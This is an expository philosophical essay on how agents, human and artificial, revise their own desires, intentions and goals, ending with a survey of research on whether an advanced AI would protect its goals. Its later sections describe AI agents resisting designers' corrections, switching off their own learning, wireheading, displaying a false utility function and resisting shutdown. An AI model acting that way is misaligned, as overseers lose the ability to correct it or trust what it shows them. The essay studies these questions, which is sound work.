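Frankfurt's original answer was that a person can commit himself decisively to one desire, so that no further question arises. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it just means refusing to ask further questions. Frankfurt then compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets £84 both times could keep checking, but he has no reason to expect a different result, so it isn't arbitrary for him to stop.

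In 1992 Frankfurt added the idea of satisfaction, which is the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. A satisfied person doesn't need a third-order desire to approve of a second-order one, because he has no inclination to change. Peeters argues that this requires too little of a person and conflicts with Frankfurt's own view that people actively shape their wills. Peeters also thinks the earlier account requires too much, because constantly deciding which desires to accept or reject could become obsessive.

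A program could easily test whether it was satisfied with its desires by checking whether any of its policies gave it a reason to change them. But a program with no policies about its desires would also pass. Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring the satisfaction to come from understanding one's own condition. SEAN could search for objections to its desires and find none, but its builders wrote the first policies it would use in that search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry about people, that someone could manipulate a person into having both a desire and the higher-order attitude that endorses it.

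The regress of higher-order desires may not arise at all. In *The first-person perspective and second-order desires*, Senderowicz (2024) argues that someone who wants a desire for its own sake must already have it in the form that matters for deliberation. On this view, the addict who wants to want to abstain already wants to abstain, and describing this as a higher-order desire adds nothing. This is plausible for the addict, but it doesn't apply to the doctor, who wants the craving as a means of understanding his patients.

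### Ranking one's own preferences

An addict who can't acquire the desires he would most like to have may still want to know which partial improvements are worth making. To decide, he needs to compare several possible sets of preferences. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how to express such comparisons in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974).

The notation A ≻ B means that an agent prefers A to B. Philosophers commonly take A and B to be states of the world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and having a certain preference is also a state of the world. A preference can therefore appear on either side of the sign. If S is smoking and N is not smoking, a reluctant smoker has these two preferences:

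S ≻ N

(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

He prefers smoking, and he would prefer to prefer not smoking. The two statements don't contradict each other, because they compare different things.

The same method works for longer rankings. Suppose he can have a cigarette (C), nicotine gum (G) or nothing (N). There are six possible rankings, and he might order four of them like this:

| His order | Ranking | What he would choose |
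|---|---|---|
| 1 | N ≻ G ≻ C | Nothing |
| 2 | G ≻ N ≻ C | Gum, or nothing if there is no gum |
| 3 | G ≻ C ≻ N | Gum, or a cigarette if there is no gum |
| 4 (now) | C ≻ G ≻ N | A cigarette |

If he can't yet prefer having nothing, he can aim for the third ranking by learning to like the gum. A program could do the same by choosing the best ranking it could reach. It could not list every ranking in a realistic case, though, because ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders.

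One objection is that a rational agent should prefer the preferences it already has. Suppose that, all things considered, a smoker values smoking at 10 and not smoking at 7. If he came to prefer not smoking, he would stop, and by his present values he would lose 3. He therefore seems to have no reason to want the change, unless the preference matters to him apart from what it makes him do. If he finds it humiliating to crave cigarettes and counts this as a loss of 5, then keeping his preference is worth only 10 − 5 = 5, and losing it is worth 7. Alternatively, the 10 may measure only his craving and leave out other things he cares about, such as his lungs.

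### Doyle's policies for desires

Doyle lists three policies that would give SEAN a reason to change a desire:

- **D1:** If a desire will lead only to bad effects for the foreseeable future, such as frustration, and has no good influence on what SEAN does, it should try to abandon the desire.
- **D2:** If a desire that it lacks might have a good influence on its behaviour, it should try to acquire the desire.
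- **D3:** If someone it admires has certain desires and not others, it should try to acquire a similar set.

Doyle thought he might give up his desire for soft drinks under D1 but keep his excessive desire to buy books, because something good nearly always came of buying them. Without the condition about good influences, D1 would require a prisoner to give up his desire for freedom if it brought him years of frustration, even if it also kept him writing to his lawyer.

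People who come to want regular exercise because it will make them more vigorous are following D2. A desire can also be useful because of how other people respond to it. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, considers choices of this kind. For instance, a lender might be able to tell who wants to repay, and lend only to them. She would refuse a borrower who values having no loan at 0, a loan he repays at 5 and a loan he keeps at 8, because he would rather keep the money. If he came to prefer repaying, he would get the loan and repay it. That outcome is worth 5 by his old preferences, compared with 0 for no loan, so he has reason to change them even by their own standard.

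D3 is often part of a larger plan. For example, someone might take up an admired person's interests to befriend them and have something to talk about. D3 is also the easiest of these policies to misuse, because an admirable surgeon may have poor taste in other things.

SEAN would acquire a basic desire much as it adopts a belief by a leap of faith, by entering the desire as a premise. It usually wouldn't need policies to defend the desire afterwards. Adding a desire this way is less troubling than adding a belief, because a desire doesn't claim that anything is true.

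### Plans that have lost their point

Intentions usually don't last as long as basic desires, but an agent that doesn't review its plans can easily keep an intention after the reason for it has gone. Under Doyle's policy I1, SEAN should therefore drop an intention if it has abandoned the plan the intention belongs to, or defeated the reason for it. The exception is an intention that SEAN still needs to clean up after what it has already done. Someone who cancels a garden party should give up the intention to buy strawberries, but keep the intention to return the chairs they hired.

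Policy I2 applies when intentions are inconsistent, for example when their priorities form a circle. A man might intend to paint a room before laying the carpet, lay the carpet before bringing in the wardrobe, and bring in the wardrobe before painting. He can't do all of this, so he has to change at least one of his priorities. As with contradictory beliefs, the policy gives him a reason to make a change but doesn't determine which change to make.

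Sometimes the reason for a plan still stands but something better comes up. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani imagines someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical. A favourite artist then announces a concert near Washington. Cariani asks when an agent in this position should reopen its decision. It is a separate problem to work out what else must change if the agent chooses the concert, such as the hotel booking.

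An agent that constantly reconsidered every option would get little done. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack designed an agent that normally ignores any option incompatible with its plans. A component called the filter override lets some of these options through for deliberation, though the agent may still reject them. The override has to take much less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the agent could deliberate about everything. It will therefore sometimes let through a bad option or miss a good one. Bratman and his colleagues did not specify how the override should choose which options to let through.

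Researchers have tested possible rules in Tileworld, a grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Pollack and Marc Ringuette's override lets a new hole through if it is worth at least a set number of points more than the current one. Their agent can then compare the holes by a rough estimate of their value:

likely value = points / (steps to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs)

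Suppose each hole needs two tiles, and the override lets a new hole through if it is worth at least 2 more points:

| Hole | Points | Steps away | Distances to its tiles | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6 | 4 | 1 and 2 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| New, far away | 8 | 14 | 3 and 3 | 8/26 = 0.31 |
| New, nearby | 5 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

The override lets the distant hole through, and the agent rejects that hole after deliberating. The override does not let through the nearby hole, which the agent would have chosen.

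Cariani objects mainly that this rule is too closely tied to one game. He also rejects three other accounts:

- David Kinny and Michael Georgeff's agents reconsider after a fixed number of turns. In their simulations, agents that stuck to each plan until it was complete did best when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered every turn did best when it changed very fast. But time passing is a poor reason to reconsider if nothing relevant has changed.
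- A desirability account compares how desirable the two options are overall. It would work for any task, but calculating this is most of the work of deliberation, so the override would save almost nothing.
- In metareasoning accounts, the agent weighs up whether it is worth deliberating. One version, by Martijn Schut and colleagues, divides the agent's average distance from the squares on the grid by the number of new holes. The agent reconsiders if the result is less than its distance from its current target. If the average is 8 and the target is 4 steps away, one new hole gives 8 and the agent carries on, while three give about 2.7 and it reconsiders. Cariani doubts that these numbers measure the value of deliberating, because they ignore how many points the holes are worth. He also thinks the agent is just checking its surroundings, which hardly counts as reasoning about its own reasoning.

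Cariani's proposal uses what he calls known determinants of desirability. These are factors that affect how desirable an option is and that the agent can assess at almost no cost, such as points and distance. The override lets an option through if it is sufficiently better than the current plan on at least one of them:

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ scores an option on factor i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. If the threshold for distance is 2 steps, the nearby hole now passes, because it is 3 steps closer than the current target. The agent compares a new option only with its current answer to the same question, so it compares a new hole only with the hole it is heading for.

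The agent might not calculate desirability from these factors. Cariani suggests that it could deliberate with its full utility function and use a rough model of that function only to decide when to reconsider. Even if the model were partly wrong, it would be a self-representation that helps cause the agent to change its plans, as Koch's definition of reflective change requires.

This is close to something a programmer could build, although Cariani has not tested it and says it needs to be compared with its rivals in simulations. One difficulty is that more factors produce more interruptions. If an option has a 5% chance of passing the threshold for each of 20 independent factors, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of passing at least one. The designer would then have to raise the thresholds or leave some factors out.

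### Values that go round in circles

Doyle also lists three policies for changing the values that SEAN uses when it deliberates:

- **V1:** If its values have turned out to be inconsistent or paradoxical, it should modify them to avoid similar problems in future.
- **V2:** If long deliberations keep reaching the same result, it should summarise that result in a new policy and use this instead.
- **V3:** If it often faces a dilemma that it can settle only at random, it should adopt a new value to save itself the effort.

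Doyle followed V2 when he decided to always hold doors for people, so that he no longer had to go through the arguments each time. V3 is less demanding than it looks. For example, a robot that often has to choose between two equally good corridors could toss a coin once and adopt the value "prefer the left". This would save effort, but nobody would say the robot had learned what matters.

V1 covers plain inconsistencies, such as one policy of going inside when it rains and another of staying outside. It also covers cyclic preferences, which Doyle illustrates with a voter who prefers candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she considers the candidates in the order C, B, A, she prefers B to C and then A to B, so she chooses A. In the order B, A, C, she prefers A to B and then C to A, so she chooses C. With three candidates in a cycle, she always chooses the one she considers last.

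A sensible voter can end up in this position because she cares about several things. Suppose she judges the candidates on three qualities and prefers whichever of two candidates is better on most of them:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A | B | C |
| Experience | B | C | A |
| Economic policy | C | A | B |

A beats B on honesty and economic policy, B beats C on honesty and experience, and C beats A on experience and economic policy. Each quality gives a consistent ranking, but together they produce a cycle. Doyle attributed such paradoxes to having to make a single decision from unrelated considerations.

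Cyclic preferences can also cost an agent money. An agent that would pay £1 to exchange any option for one it prefers could pay to exchange A for C, C for B and then B for A, ending up with A again and £3 less.

V1 would lead SEAN to break the cycle, which it could do by reversing any one of the three preferences. Reversing the preference for C over A makes A the winner, reversing A over B makes B the winner, and reversing B over C makes C the winner. SEAN would therefore choose the candidate by choosing which preference to reverse. It needs a standard for this choice, but Doyle wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had explored how to revise values.

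An agent needs more than consistency to judge which of its desires to change. If a landlord's greed conflicts with his kindness to tenants, he can become more consistent by giving up either one.

### Using a standard to judge its replacement

The obvious way for an agent to judge new values is by its present ones, but this tends to favour keeping the present ones. Suppose a delivery robot scores its driving with a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety, and considers swapping the two weights. It expects to drive fast if it keeps the current weights and carefully if it swaps them.

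| Driving style | Speed | Safety | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Careful | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The change would be a loss by the old weights, from 7.6 to 5.5. But if the robot made the change, it would then judge by the new weights, and going back would be a loss, from 7.5 to 4.4. This kind of reasoning underlies the argument that an ideal agent would keep its goals.

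Koch calls this problem the evaluative lock. If the agent uses its old standard to approve the new one, the change still depends on the old standard. If it uses some other standard, someone has to state what that standard is and how it relates to the old one. The agent might later revise that standard too, but it has to hold something fixed while making any particular judgment. Koch therefore concludes that any guarantee about such a change is relative to whatever the agent held fixed when judging it.

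Koch describes three ways a standard can still change. An agent's surroundings may alter it without any explicit decision, as when someone moves to a quieter town and gradually stops caring about promotion. An agent may commit to an experience without knowing how it will affect its values. Or an artificial system may copy itself, try a new standard on the copy in an isolated environment, and judge the result by its existing standard.

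The last of these is the most practical for a program. The delivery robot could give the new weights to a copy and run it in simulation for a month. The robot might discover that careful drivers break down so rarely that they also deliver faster, so the change would score better under its old weights. It would then have corrected a mistaken prediction about careful driving, but it would still care about speed more than safety. If its original prediction was right, the trial would confirm that the change is bad by the old standard, even if it might be good by a better one.

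Changing standards also carries more risk than changing a skill. Koch points out that a fault in the part of a system that makes revisions can damage the system's ability to notice and correct later faults. If an agent can change both its standards and how it revises itself, it is also unclear what must stay the same for it to count as the same agent.

### Changes that nobody can assess beforehand

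People can't test a change on a copy of themselves. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that they therefore can't make some of their biggest decisions in the usual rational way. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as what a durian tastes like. Some also change what people care about most. Paul's main examples are having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

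The usual way to make a decision is to choose the option with the highest expected value. But a woman who has never had a child doesn't know what having one would be like for her, so on Paul's view she can't assign a value to that option. Having a child may also change her preferences so much that she no longer holds the values she based the decision on.

A woman deciding whether to have a child could ask parents or read surveys of how happy they are. Paul doubts that this is enough, because she would be replacing her own view of her future with an average over other people. Paul suggests that she could instead base her decision on whether she wants to discover what life as a parent is like, whatever it turns out to be. That is a possible reason for having a child, but it is an equally good reason for choosing other unfamiliar lives, including some very bad ones.

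The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that not knowing the value of an outcome is just another form of uncertainty. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −5, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. He also proposed combining the values of a person's present and future selves by giving each a weight. Suppose she values remaining childless at 6 and being a parent at 3, but would value being a parent at 9 once she was one. If w is the weight on her present values, and remaining childless would still be worth 6 to her later, then parenthood is worth:

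3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

This is more than 6 only if w is less than 0.5. But to choose w, she has to decide how much her present values should count, which was the original problem.

An artificial agent could do better than a person on the first half of Paul's problem. If it can copy itself, the copy can have the experience and report how much it values it. The agent could also inspect how the copy's preferences had changed. But a copy that has become a vampire may recommend becoming one, and the agent still has to decide how much that recommendation should count. It could use Pettigrew's formula to decide only after a designer had chosen the weights.

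Koch treats Paul's cases as only a limiting example of an agent changing its own standards. They would count as reflective changes only if the person made her choice partly because she foresaw that it would change her values. Someone who has a child mainly because her sister has one may end up with new values without meaning to.

### Growing into a value

Paul's examples centre on a single decision, but people also acquire values over years. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses someone who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to value classical music. There seems to be a dilemma about her reasons. If her existing values justify taking the class, she is only pursuing what she already cares about. If they don't, she seems to have no reason to take it.

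Callard's solution is that the student already partly grasps the value and knows that her grasp is partial. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which anticipate a better reason that she can't yet fully understand. If someone asks why she is listening to a symphony that bores her, she can mention her grade, but she would admit that this isn't the whole answer. She hopes to give a better one when she knows more. She therefore treats her present standard as defective and is guided by the one she is trying to acquire.

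Someone who takes up opera so that he can talk to his boss and get promoted isn't aspiring in this sense, because he already fully understands the promotion he wants. SEAN isn't aspiring either when it follows Doyle's policy D3 and copies a person's interests just to make friends. It comes closer to aspiring if it copies someone because it suspects that they can see something it can't.

This way, the agent doesn't have to justify a finished replacement by its old standard, but the new standard may be a bad one. Cult recruits are also told that they will understand later, and they may later say sincerely that they do. Endorsing a value now can't show that someone was right to acquire it, because successful indoctrination also leads people to endorse their new values.

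A program could imitate part of the process. It could adopt a value provisionally, give it little influence at first, and consult a teacher who already holds it. It could then predict the teacher's judgments of pieces of music it had not heard, giving the value more influence as its predictions improved and dropping it if they didn't improve after a fixed number of lessons. A programmer could build this today, but someone would have to choose the teacher, and the program would be measuring its agreement with that teacher. It could learn to predict almost every judgment without itself preferring one symphony to another.

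## Whether an ideal agent would change its own goals

The delivery robot would refuse to put safety above speed, because it would judge the new weights by its present ones. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals for the same reason. He had in mind an agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. Such an agent might rewrite any of its skills and correct any of its beliefs, but it would normally refuse to replace its utility function.

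### The argument for refusing

Suppose an agent's goal function counts only paperclips, and someone offers to replace it with one that counts healthy ecosystems. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the agent would normally refuse, because it has to judge the offer by its current function, and accepting would lead it to neglect paperclips and look after ecosystems.

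An agent can tend to preserve its goal without fearing change or feeling attached to the goal. Omohundro called this tendency a "drive" only in the sense that it will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts it. His other drives include improving oneself, avoiding damage and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized this idea in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few such aims are useful for almost any final goal.

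Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that a superintelligent agent built to maximise paperclips would also be good at ethical reasoning, so it would realise that paperclips aren't worth much and change its goal. Häggström replied that the agent could consider the question, but would judge the answer by how many paperclips resulted. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why such an intelligent agent couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until a worthier aim turned up, rather than simply to maximise them. He allowed that the matter is less settled if some moral truths hold whatever an agent's goals are.

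His answer to Lindenfors makes the claim hard to test, because if every agent that changes its goal had a different goal all along, no change of goal could count as a counterexample. The answer also leaves open how many real agents have a fixed final goal. Häggström doubts that people do, and suggests that they try out one aim after another partly because they can't see clearly what they want. Callard's music student would fit this description, although on Callard's account the student is learning to value something and isn't just confused.

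### A model of an agent that can rewrite itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and found two kinds of agent for which it fails. In their model, time passes in steps. At each step t the agent chooses an action with two parts:

aₜ = (xₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ is what the agent does in the world, such as moving a chess piece, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function it chooses for the next step. If it chooses the function it already has, its goal stays the same. The agent then receives an observation from the environment, and the next step begins.

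The function gives each step a score from 0 to 1. Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies a score k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

A second version of the model lets the agent replace its decision rule, which determines its next action from everything that has happened so far. (Reinforcement-learning researchers call this rule a policy, but it isn't a policy in Doyle's sense.) Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a rule that never changes can include "avoid moves that have lost points before". This applies to the Q-learning program on the grid, even though it changed its stored values after every move.

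The paper's example is a chess program that receives a reward for winning and enters its moves as text. It discovers that, because of a bug, a certain command will replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future. A designer must decide which utility function will score future steps and whose actions the agent will predict when it looks ahead.

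| Agent | Function that scores a future step | Actions it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have by then | Those of its present rule (its future rule would lead to the same result) |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Those of its present rule |
| Realistic | Its present function | Those of the rule it will have by then |

If hₖ is everything that has happened up to the end of step k, the hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

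uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

The ignorant and realistic agents both maximise the expected value of

uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

They differ only in how they work out the expectation. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep acting as it does now, even if it is about to change itself.

### Paperclips or a perfect score

Suppose an agent operates a paperclip machine. Its function returns 0.6 for a day when it runs the machine and 0 for a day when it does nothing. Since γ is 0.9, the highest possible total, from a value of 1 every day, is 10. This morning only, the agent can replace its function with one that always returns 1. It will run the machine today either way. If it replaces its function, it will have no reason to work from tomorrow on, so suppose it stops.

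| Agent | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score every day. The ignorant agent expects to keep making paperclips with the new function, so it is indifferent between accepting and refusing the change. If it accepts, it will actually score 0.6 by the paperclip function, not the 6 it expected. Only the realistic agent predicts that it will stop working and counts this as a loss.

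Whether the realistic agent accepts a change depends on what its successor would do. If the successor would work on half the days at random, accepting would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, less than the 6 from refusing. If the successor were certain to run the machine every day, both options would be worth 6 and the agent could accept.

### What holds in general

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each type. The proof for the hedonistic agent is short. No step can score more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). A plan that installs the constant function reaches this maximum in every possible future, so it is optimal whatever the original goal was. The resulting agent could be dangerous. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and people might find it hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone switches it off.

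If two plans are identical except that they install different successors, an ignorant agent predicts both futures from its present rule. It therefore predicts the same actions, observations and scores for each, values the plans equally, and may choose either. It has no wish to harm itself, but it could do so by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

According to the theorem, if the realistic agent starts out acting optimally by its original function, every later version will too. Suppose today's version acts optimally by the original function but installs a successor that would act badly after some observation tomorrow. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, this successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original rule. Installing it was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. So tomorrow's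 version also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to each day after that.

Hibbard showed in 2012 that one optimal policy for such an agent is never to modify itself. That result left open whether the agent might do something harmful when two options tied. The later theorem rules this out, while allowing harmless changes such as switching to a faster program that makes the same choices. It applies only to situations that the agent actually reaches, and it does not cover tampering with observations. A realistic chess program would not change its utility function but might still make the board show wins that never happened, much as some agents would use a delusion box.

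Everitt and colleagues describe it as nearly tautological that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since it is defined as maximising that function. Their theorems also show that Omohundro's argument requires an agent that can foresee how a change will affect its behaviour and that judges the result by its present utility function. A very intelligent agent might work out the effects of a change by itself, but how it evaluates its future is part of its design.

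It is also not always good for an agent to keep its goal. If the designers of a realistic agent made a mistake in its utility function, the agent would resist their attempts to correct the mistake. Suppose they want a household robot to learn its owner's tastes by updating its function each week. In the first week, the robot might realise that later updates will make it act against its present function, and switch the learning off. It might also stop trying new things, because exploring usually lowers its expected score.

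### Mistakes that grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined the effects of four small faults, each of size at most ε. The agent may choose actions that are not quite the best, have a utility function that differs from the one people want, have inaccurate beliefs about its environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate.

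Only an agent that chooses slightly worse actions can deteriorate over successive self-modifications. At step t, the most it can lose from then on, compared with the best it could have done, is about

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, this limit grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

The limit grows because the agent discounts later losses. At step 1, it multiplies a loss that begins at step 67 by 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.001. Losing all 10 points from then on therefore counts as a loss of just under 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error. So the agent may accept a chain of modifications that ends with a useless successor. Heavier discounting lets this happen sooner. With γ at 0.5, the limit reaches its maximum by step 9.

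The other three faults don't build up in this way. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still chooses perfectly by that function, so it has no reason to create a successor with a worse one. However long the agent runs, its loss never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the numbers in the table.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody steps in to correct it. They also limit only the size of each error, although a real agent might make large errors less often than small ones. Still, the result shows that an agent that is nearly ideal at every step may not stay closely aligned with its original goal. In the worst case, its mistakes seem negligible when judged from step 1 but are serious for the people who depend on it at step 67.

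### When a new goal serves the old one

Omohundro recognised three exceptions to his rule, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) starts from these exceptions. An agent may care about the form of its own utility function, as a person may have desires about their own desires. It may need the resources used to store the function. A small probe might replace a huge table of preferences with a short summary to make room for its data. Finally, others may treat the agent better if they can see that its goal has changed.

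Others may treat an agent better if they trust its new goals. In a case like MacIntosh's, the lender would lend only to someone who wanted to repay. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a similar exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, making it easier for other agents to deal with it.

A change can also deter an attack. Suppose a thief could steal wire worth 3 from the paperclip agent. If the agent retaliated, the thief would lose 5 and the agent would lose a further 1. Once the wire has gone, retaliating would only mean fewer paperclips, so an agent that values only paperclips won't do it. A thief who can read the agent's function knows this and steals the wire. If the agent first rewrites its function so that it values retaliation, the thief can expect to end up with 3 − 5 = −2 and has reason to stay away.

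This works only if the thief looks. If the thief steals anyway with probability p, the agent's expected loss is 4p with the new function, compared with a certain loss of 3 with the old one. The change is worthwhile when p is less than 0.75. The agent would do even better to display a false function and keep its real one, so the argument for a genuine change depends on others being able to detect a fake.

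Having code that others can easily read can also leave an agent open to threats. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and any paperclips the captor finds if it refuses, but promises to create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the maximiser promptly rewrites its goal.

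An ideal agent would change its own goal to resist a kidnapper's threats under either of the two classical theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory compares what each act would bring about, and evidential decision theory compares what each act would be evidence for. The result seems to differ under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, including in other people's predictions of that procedure. If the procedure refuses ultimatums and a would-be kidnapper can predict this, the kidnapper has less reason to issue one. Such an agent might be able to resist threats without first changing its goal.

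In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay in the morning if the person had the intention at midnight, whether or not they go on to drink. The person knows that by the afternoon they will either have the money or not, and that drinking will only make them ill, so it is hard to see how they could sincerely intend to drink.

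The money gives the agent a reason to want to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Hieronymi found the same difficulty with rewards for beliefs. An agent that can edit its goals could get round this by giving itself a strong desire to drink the toxin tomorrow, and the intention would follow. If the money is worth 100 to it and the illness costs 1, the change is worth 99 by its present utility function. It couldn't set the desire to expire in the morning, because it would then know at midnight that it wasn't going to drink, and so couldn't intend to. Kavka ruled out tricks such as hypnosis, and the billionaire offering the money might well object to this one too.

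In all these cases of trust, threats and rewards, someone else responds to what the agent values. Everitt and colleagues excluded such responses by assuming that the agent's observations don't depend on its changes to itself. Without that assumption, a realistic agent may replace its goal because doing so serves its present goal. As in Koch's evaluative lock, the agent still judges the new goal by its old standard, but after the change it acts on the new goal.

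Miller and colleagues conclude that if more intelligent agents are better at finding useful changes to their goals, then what they value will depend partly on how intelligent they are. That would conflict with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Agents that begin with very different goals might come to share some, such as keeping promises. This is plausible among agents that can inspect each other's code. An agent that nobody could inspect, or that had nothing to fear and nothing to trade, would have much less reason to change its goals.

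An agent with several goals may have a further reason to drop one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether an agent will try to stay in existence just because doing so helps with one of its goals, since it may have other goals that matter more to it. The argument that an agent will keep its goals has the same gap. Suppose someone values visits from friends five times as much as a tidy house, and his friends stay away because they can see that any mess upsets him. Keeping the goal of tidiness helps keep his house tidy, but judged by all his current goals, he would do better to drop it.

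### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject Omohundro's basic reasoning, which the exceptions so far do not challenge. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to take a means that its goals require.

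In a critic's simplified version of an example from Southan and his co-authors, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and does nothing about the wall on the second day. Southan and his co-authors conclude that she isn't means-irrational on either day, because she works towards the goal while she has it and no longer has it when she stops.

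The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she presses. Deciding not to press seems just as irrational as throwing away her only brush.

Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to throw away a means one will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Marian would wake up with a goal she couldn't achieve if she had thrown away her brush, but not if she had given up the goal. The critic thought they were wrong to locate the irrationality in the later failure, because being means-irrational consists in not taking the necessary means, and a person can do that long before she fails to achieve her goal.

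Who is right depends partly on how philosophers understand means-end rationality. On the "wide-scope" view, it forbids having an end and believing that some means is necessary for it while not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out of this combination: intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. Someone who wants to catch the six o'clock train and thinks he must get up at five can set his alarm or decide not to travel. Persuading himself that he needn't get up at five would seem less rational. On this view Marian may drop her goal as soon as she sees the button. But if she keeps the goal all day without intending to press the button, she has the forbidden combination throughout.

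The disagreement also appears in the formal model. Suppose an agent loses a point for each step at which it fails to meet a goal it has at that step. Marian loses 0 points whether she keeps her goal and paints the wall or abandons the goal. She is therefore indifferent between the two, as an ignorant agent would be, although she foresees exactly what will happen. A hedonistic agent would actively prefer a new goal that gave it a higher score. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan denied that the argument was about hedonistic agents or implied that any agent would change its goal. He claimed only that such a change wouldn't be instrumentally irrational.

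Another participant in the discussion suspected that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. He described two actions that each produce ten paperclips, one of which also switches the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the next ten paperclips is indifferent between the actions, while one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make avoids the switch. Southan replied that short-sightedness was irrelevant and that a better objection would target the argument's account of what having a goal involves. He defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. A third participant objected that someone who doesn't mind whether an end comes about hardly has it as a goal, and Southan accepted that this point needed more work.

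The dispute seems to depend on this. If Marian's desire for a blue wall is a desire for it to be blue tomorrow, whatever she wants by then, she has a reason to press the button. Most human goals are like this. Someone who hates murder, as Gandhi did, would refuse a drug that made him enjoy killing, even though he wouldn't mind the killing after taking it. Southan agreed that an agent might keep its goals for reasons other than means-rationality, and found it plausible that AI systems will have preferences of this sort. But that would be a claim about the systems people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro's argument was supposed to cover almost any advanced system, including ones quite unlike people.

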